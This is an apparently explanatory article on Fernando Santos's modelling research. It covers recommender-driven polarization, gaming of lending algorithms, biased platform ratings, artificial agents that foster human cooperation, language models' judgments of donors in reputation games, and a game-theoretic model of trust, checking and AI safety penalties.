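| | Mostly similar opinions (ρ above 0.5) | Mostly mutual friends (ρ below 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| **Strength at which opinions split** | about 1 | above 1 |
| **Resulting network** | two separate camps of similar size | one large majority and many small opposing groups |
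| **Average opinion** | close to neutral | leans to one side |

The paper measures polarization as the standard deviation of opinions, which is lower when mutual friends dominate. But the standard deviation can be lower without opinions being more moderate. If everyone is at 9.95 or −9.95, an even split gives a standard deviation of about 10, while a 90–10 split gives about 6. The paper therefore also reports radicalization, the average distance of opinions from zero.

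Radicalization was lowest when the two kinds of recommendation were combined. With a strong preference for similar opinions (β = 4), it was lowest when ρ was between 0.5 and 0.75 and mutual friends had a weak effect (η below 0.4). The population then formed two camps of similar size that remained connected, and the links between them kept both from becoming extreme. One side took over when ρ was below 0.5, and the camps drew apart and became more extreme when it was above 0.75.

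So although recommending people with mutual friends caused polarization in the 2021 study, a small amount of it can reduce extremism compared with matching people by opinion. People with mutual friends sometimes disagree, and a recommender that looks only at opinions would rarely connect them.

This works only in a limited range. In their *Supplementary Material*, Dantas Franco and colleagues report that once ρ exceeds 0.65, radicalization is lowest only when the algorithm favours people with few mutual friends (negative η), and users may not find such suggestions useful. There was also no clear benefit at β = 1. The main patterns of polarization and fragmentation held when the researchers raised the population from 100 to 300, which is still tiny compared with a real platform.

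### Gaming a scoring algorithm

Lenders and employers also use algorithms to decide who gets a loan or a job, and applicants who know how the scoring works can adapt to it. Some improve their finances or skills, while others fake their data. Computer scientists call the problem of designing algorithms for such applicants strategic classification. Santos began working on it with Flavia Barsotti of the bank ING. In their 2022 model, applicants could copy one another as well as work out their own best response. The more applicants relied on copying, the less their behaviour harmed the algorithm's accuracy, according to *Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (Couto, Barsotti and Santos, 2025).

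The 2025 paper lets the lenders adapt too. Lenders choose a low, medium or high threshold, and both they and the applicants tend to switch to strategies that earn more. Faking costs applicants less than real improvement. In the basic version, lenders can't detect it:

| Applicant | Low threshold | Medium threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would repay, changes nothing | accepted | accepted | rejected |
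| Would repay, improves further | accepted | accepted | accepted |
| Would not repay, fakes data | accepted | accepted | rejected |
| Would not repay at first, then improves | accepted | accepted | rejected |

A medium threshold is fair to people who would repay, but it also lets in those who fake their data. So lenders tend to become strict, and reliable applicants have to make improvements they did not need. People who could have become reliable have no reason to try, because a strict lender would reject them anyway.

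Better detection of fake data reduces these costs. When detection is imperfect, lenders can offer recourse, which means telling rejected applicants what to change to be accepted. If strict lenders do this, the population can go through cycles in which applicants improve, lenders relax their thresholds, faking spreads and lenders become strict again. In the model, retraining the algorithm faster can lead to a state in which unqualified applicants who fake their data prevail.

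### Biased ratings on service platforms

Ratings on platforms for rides or rented rooms reward people for treating strangers well, much as reputations do in Santos's Lisbon models, but they can also reflect prejudice. In *Fairness Dynamics in Digital Economy Platforms with Biased Ratings*, Smit and Santos (2026) modelled a platform with 20 service providers from a dominant group and 20 from a marginalised one. Providers choose between high and low effort, and users rate them good or bad according to their latest job. But with probability ε, a user gives a bad rating to a marginalised provider who made a high effort.

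Each job brings in 1.2 and high effort costs 1, so a conscientious provider earns 0.2 per job and needs six times as many jobs to earn as much as a careless one. Providers in the dominant group will therefore make the effort only if a good rating makes them more than six times as likely to be chosen as a bad one. If ε is 0.3, a marginalised provider who always makes an effort still has a bad rating 30% of the time, and the required ratio rises to about eight. This is why, with ten search results and ε = 0.3, reserving five places for well-rated providers motivated only the dominant group, while reserving all ten motivated both groups.

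Showing more well-rated providers gives users better service, but beyond a certain point it takes work away from marginalised providers, whose ratings understate their effort. Smit and Santos found that platforms could largely avoid this trade-off by reserving some places for well-rated members of the marginalised group. With 20 search results and users who paid close attention to ratings, the fairest number of reserved places rose from 3 at ε = 0.15 to 9 at ε = 0.5. User experience hardly changed, because users still saw as many high-effort providers as before.

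A platform would have to estimate the bias, and reserving too many places would disadvantage the other group. But even with a very uncertain estimate, reserving places gave fairer results in the model than ignoring group membership. In the model, users can't tell which group a provider belongs to before choosing. On real platforms they often can, and Smit and Santos cite evidence that Airbnb hosts accept guests with Black-sounding names 16% less often than those with White-sounding names. Changing the search results would not stop users from discriminating in the same way when choosing from the list.

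## Cooperation with and among AI systems: the Amsterdam work

The algorithms in RE-LINK only influence whom people meet. In other work at Amsterdam, Santos studies machines that play the donation game themselves, advise people on whom to think well of, or make up the whole population. He has done much of this work with Alexandre Pires, a doctoral student in his group.

### Artificial agents among people

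*Artificial Agents Facilitate Human Cooperation Through Indirect Reciprocity* (Pires and Santos, 2024) models a population of 100 in which some members are artificial agents with a fixed strategy. Reputations are public. The people can help everyone, no one or only those with good reputations, and they tend to copy members who earn more, including the agents.

With *b* = 2 and *c* = 1, hardly anybody helps when there are no agents. A simplified case, with only discriminators and people who never help, and no mistakes, shows why. Under stern judging or simple standing, the discriminators earn more only if they make up more than *c*/*b* of the population, which here is half. A few people who try discriminating will usually give it up long before discriminators reach that share.

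Agents that discriminate change this because people can copy them but they never copy anyone, so the strategy keeps gaining followers even while it earns less. Nearly everyone cooperated under these two norms once agents made up about 5% of the population. Agents had to make up about 15% when the benefit was only 1.1 times the cost, which raises the threshold in the simplified case from 50% to 91%.

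Agents with other strategies did not increase cooperation. Those that helped everyone left people's behaviour largely unchanged, because people who never helped could exploit them. Even a small share of agents that never helped anyone destroyed cooperation under every norm, including when the benefit was high.

In the 2019 model of fairness, people copy machines as readily as they copy each other. Pires and Santos also tested a version in which people can't copy the machines at all. The machines had a weaker effect, but the pattern was the same, because they still change how much each strategy earns.

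### The punishment dilemma

When reputations are private, disagreements spread, and discriminators can get a bad reputation for refusals they thought were justified. Researchers call this the punishment dilemma.

Pires and Santos (2025), in *Artificial Agents Mitigate the Punishment Dilemma of Indirect Reciprocity*, added one artificial agent to a population of 100 people with private reputations. The agent resembles a chatbot that talks to many users but keeps one record of them all, and it helps only those it considers good. In any interaction, a person meets the agent with probability τ and another person otherwise. People in the model can't copy the agent. They judge it only by whether it helps, whatever norm they apply to one another. This assumption is based on research in which people judged machines by their actions and humans by their intentions.

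Without the agent, cooperation was close to zero under every norm except image score, where it stayed below 65%. Occasional contact with the agent raised cooperation greatly under simple standing and moderately under image score. Stern judging and shunning required much more contact, but then cooperation jumped to almost 100%.

The jump comes at the point where helping everyone starts to earn more than helping no one. If there are no human discriminators, people who help everyone give as much to refusers as to each other, so only the agent rewards helping. Even if the agent tells the two types apart perfectly, helping everyone earns more only when τ*b* > *c*. With *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, people must meet the agent in more than a third of their interactions. If nobody makes mistakes, a lone helper among refusers needs about two-thirds under stern judging, because the agent also rates refusers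 as good when they turn away someone it rates as bad.

Once cooperation is established, most people help everyone and leave it to the agent to discriminate. They therefore depend on the agent, and if it were withdrawn, the model would return to its original state, in which hardly anyone helps under most norms.

The agent doesn't always bring people's opinions closer together, either. It reduced disagreement under simple standing and stern judging but increased it under shunning, where almost everyone had agreed that almost everyone was bad. The increase meant that at least some people had good reputations.

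Neither study included human participants. Santos has since co-written *Cooperation Through Indirect Reciprocity in Child-Robot Interactions* (2025).

### Language models as judges

Machines can also affect reputations without playing the game, if people ask them for an opinion. In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025) gave 21 language models short stories in which a donor helps or refuses to help a recipient. They told each model its previous judgment of the recipient and asked whether the donor was now good or bad.

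The researchers combined five ways of wording the story, two actions, two reputations, 240 ordered pairs of names and nine contexts, such as a request for money, to get 43,200 prompts. They counted "good" as 1 and "bad" as 0, then averaged the answers for each combination of action and reputation. This gives four numbers, which together describe the model's norm. Five examples show how much the norms differed:

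| Share of donors labelled good | Helps good recipient | Refuses good recipient | Helps bad recipient | Refuses bad recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3.3 70B** | 100% | 2% | 27% | 83% |
| **Claude 3.5 Haiku** | 100% | 0% | 96% | 14% |
| **GPT-4o** | 100% | 20% | 100% | 69% |
| **Grok 2** | 100% | 0% | 72% | 51% |
| **Llama 2 7B** | 100% | 85% | 100% | 84% |

Most models gave similar judgments of donors facing good recipients. When the recipient was bad, most rated helping as good but differed on refusing, which put them between the image score and simple standing norms. Only Llama 3.3 70B came close to stern judging.

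Pires and colleagues then put these norms into an evolutionary model of 100 people who all adopt the language model's verdicts. With public reputations and *b* five times *c*, the cooperation index was about 0.96 for norms near stern judging, 0.75 near simple standing, 0.51 near image score and 0.24 near shunning. Part of stern judging's lead in the 2016 Lisbon results came from populations that helped only the bad. Stern judging still comes first in this model, which excludes that strategy, so the Lisbon results are supported in this respect.

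Small departures from a norm can greatly reduce cooperation. GPT-4o's judgements resemble the simple standing norm, but they led to little cooperation because the model approved of a fifth of the donors who refused to help a recipient with a good reputation. Llama 2 7B approved of nearly everyone, so refusing had almost no consequences and cooperation collapsed.

With private reputations, Llama 3.3 70B went from the best result to the worst, with almost no cooperation. People who consult the same model can still disagree, because its rating of a donor depends on what each person already thought of the recipient. Suppose a donor helps a recipient about whom two observers disagree. Llama 3.3 70B would rate the donor good every time for one observer, but only about a quarter of the time for the other. With Claude 3.5 Haiku the figures are 100% and 96%, so the observers would rarely disagree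 about the donor. Haiku's norm, which is close to image score, gave moderate cooperation in both settings.

The researchers also tried to steer four of the models by adding an instruction to the prompt. Asking a model to imagine itself in the donor's place, or to consider what would happen if everyone judged as it did, had inconsistent effects. With the second instruction, Llama 3.1 8B approved of only 2% of donors who helped a good recipient, down from 85%.

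Telling the models that the goal was to maximise cooperation moved all four towards image score. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, approved of 87% of donors who helped a bad recipient, up from 62%, and of 44% who refused one, down from 70%. Image score suits private reputations, but stern judging would have served the stated goal far better when reputations were public.

The verdicts also varied with irrelevant details, as changing the gender or apparent regional origin of the names shifted the average approval rate by nearly 10% at most. On average, the models were more lenient when a woman refused a man than when a man refused a woman. Some models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, often declined to answer, especially when the donor had refused to help. The averages leave out these replies, so they may misrepresent how such models respond to real users.

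Newer models have replaced those in the study. Within most model families, newer or larger versions were closer to simple standing, but the Llama and Gemma families did not follow this pattern, so the pattern is a poor basis for predicting how current models judge. The study also assumes that everyone uses one model and always accepts its opinion. Pires and colleagues propose testing how far people follow a model's opinion, and modelling populations that use several models.

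### Programs that learn to cooperate

Santos's 2024 grant from the Dutch research council concerns artificial agents that learn, unlike those in the hybrid models, which never change. The project studies how knowledge of human reputation systems can help design cooperative groups of artificial agents, according to the University of Amsterdam's *Fernando P. Santos involved in a granted NWO M project* (2024). Its premise is that such agents will probably face the same dilemmas that humans evolved to solve.

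Multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several programs learn by trial and error in a shared environment, has the same basic problem as the donation game, and cooperation fails to develop. Reputation could help, but it could also lead to favouritism. Santos studied this with Martin Smit, another of his doctoral students, in *Learning Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games with Indirect Reciprocity* (2024). Their shorter paper, *Fairness and Cooperation between Independent Reinforcement Learners through Indirect Reciprocity*, describes a model in which agents can consider both reputation and group membership. The agents may learn to help only their own group, according to the announcement of a seminar by Santos in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Updates in Cooperative AI*.

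A high cooperation index can hide unequal payoffs between groups. Suppose 80% of agents belong to one group and 20% to another, they meet at random, and everyone helps only their own group. The index is then 0.68. But with *b* = 5 and *c* = 1, members of the large group earn 3.2 per round and members of the small one 0.8, although both follow the same rule.

*Learning to Cooperate with Minimal Observability*, a paper for AAAI's 2026 conference, examines how much agents need to know about each other to cooperate. Santos is the third of its four authors, who include Leung and Turrini. In the study, 30 agents play the prisoner's dilemma. Two agents who cooperate get 3 points each, and two who defect get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other nothing. In each round, every agent chooses a partner, who can't refuse.

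The agents use Q-learning, which means that they keep an estimate of how much each action is worth in each situation. After acting, an agent adjusts the estimate slightly:

new estimate = old estimate + 0.005 × (reward received + expected future reward − old estimate)

The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but 1% of the time it picks at random. All it remembers about another agent is that agent's last known action.

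When agents knew only what others had done to them, exploitation became the most common outcome. Leung and colleagues then let one randomly chosen agent watch each game. This only doubled the records from each game, from two to four, but it let agents learn about players they had not met. After about 17,000 episodes of learning, more than 90% of games ended in mutual cooperation.

The observers assign no labels and ignore whom an action was aimed at, so their records are as crude as image scores. These records may have been enough because agents could choose their partners. An agent can avoid a known defector by choosing someone else, whereas discriminators in the donation game have to refuse bad recipients, which puts their own reputations at risk.

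### Joining two kinds of model

Mutual cooperation and exploitation among these agents were roughly level from about episode 1,000 to episode 12,500, and then cooperation rose sharply. Someone who stopped the simulation at episode 10,000 could have concluded that the agents would never do better.

Such sudden changes are a central theme of *Collective cooperative intelligence*, the 2025 perspective article by Barfuss, Flack and colleagues that came partly out of RE-LINK. They argue for combining two fields. Complex systems science has simple models of cooperation that researchers can analyse fully, but the individuals in them are often unrealistically simple. Multi-agent reinforcement learning has more sophisticated individuals, but its simulations require a lot of computation and are hard to interpret. They propose describing the average course of learning with equations, so that researchers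 can find every state in which a group might settle and the points at which it tips from one to another.

In their example, two agents share an environment that can collapse. Each agent that defects adds 10 percentage points to the chance of collapse in each step. After a collapse, both suffer losses until the environment recovers, which takes 100 steps on average. Whether the agents learn to cooperate depends on the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much they value future rewards. Below 0.7 they always learn to defect, and above 0.85 they always learn to cooperate. In between, the outcome depends on how they start.

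In that middle range, whether the agents cooperate depends on their history. If the discount factor rises slowly while they keep learning, they switch to cooperation at about 0.83. If it then falls, they keep cooperating until it reaches about 0.7. The article suggests that slower learning near such a tipping point could serve as an early warning.

All 14 authors helped write the article, but Wolfram Barfuss designed and carried out the research. Santos's name comes last because the names after Barfuss's are in alphabetical order. The article sets out a shared agenda. One of its open questions is how cooperation can emerge in large, diverse groups of intelligent individuals.

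### Trust in AI and its governance

Santos also contributed to *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026), which models how the public and AI developers respond to each other and defines trust as checking less often. Users deal with a developer repeatedly. Each user either always uses the developer's AI system, never uses it, or checks what the developer does and responds. Some of those who check become trusting after a run of safe behaviour and then check only occasionally. A user who checks the first 10 of 100 rounds and a tenth of the rest makes 19 checks instead of 100.

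Developers choose whether to make their systems safe, which costs extra, or unsafe, which brings a penalty if anyone uses them. Suppose a developer earns 4 per round from a user, safety costs 1, and they could deal with each other for ten rounds. The developer's average payoff per round is then:

| Users | Safe system | Unsafe system, penalty of 0.5 | Unsafe system, penalty of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
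| **Use it without checking** | 3 | 3.5 | 2 |
| **Check every round and stop if it is unsafe** | 3 | 0.35 | 0.2 |
| **Never use it** | −1 | 0 | 0 |

If all users check, developers do better by building safe systems, even when the penalty for unsafe ones is low. But once all developers are safe, users who don't check save money, and others copy them. As checking disappears, a penalty of 0.5 no longer deters developers from cutting corners, which saves them 1, so unsafe systems spread. People keep using these systems if they are still of some use and stop if they do more harm than good.

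A penalty greater than the cost of safety prevents this slide, but it can't revive a market that has already collapsed. When nobody uses AI, a safe developer loses money and an unsafe one pays no penalty. Recovery requires some users to try a system and drop it if it proves unsafe, which they will do only if checking is cheap. Bashir and colleagues therefore find that AI will be safe and widely used only if penalties exceed the extra cost of safety and users can afford to check at least occasionally. They conclude that governments should keep AI development transparent.

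Enforcement is easier in the model than in practice. In the model, every unsafe system in use incurs the penalty, there is no regulator who might miss a violation, and checks always reveal whether a system is safe. In practice, few users could determine whether an AI system is safe.

*Trust or Check?* has 24 authors, and its corresponding author is The Anh Han of Teesside University. Smit is one of six joint first authors, while Santos is in the middle of the list, so the paper is weak evidence of his own views on regulation. The papers he wrote with Pires are a better guide. In their study of language models, Santos, Pires and their co-authors point out that the models' norms are a by-product of training, neither designed to sustain cooperation nor shaped by communities from different cultures. They want developers to align these norms carefully and offer their method as a way to monitor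 them.

In their 2024 paper, Pires and Santos raise ethical concerns about autonomous systems that dictate what counts as acceptable behaviour. They add that their results do not justify trusting AI uncritically, even though cooperation rose most when people always thought well of the agents. In 2025 they wrote that they do not endorse algorithmic discrimination. But the agents in both models promote cooperation by refusing to help people with bad reputations, so anyone building such a system would have to decide whose idea of "bad" to use.
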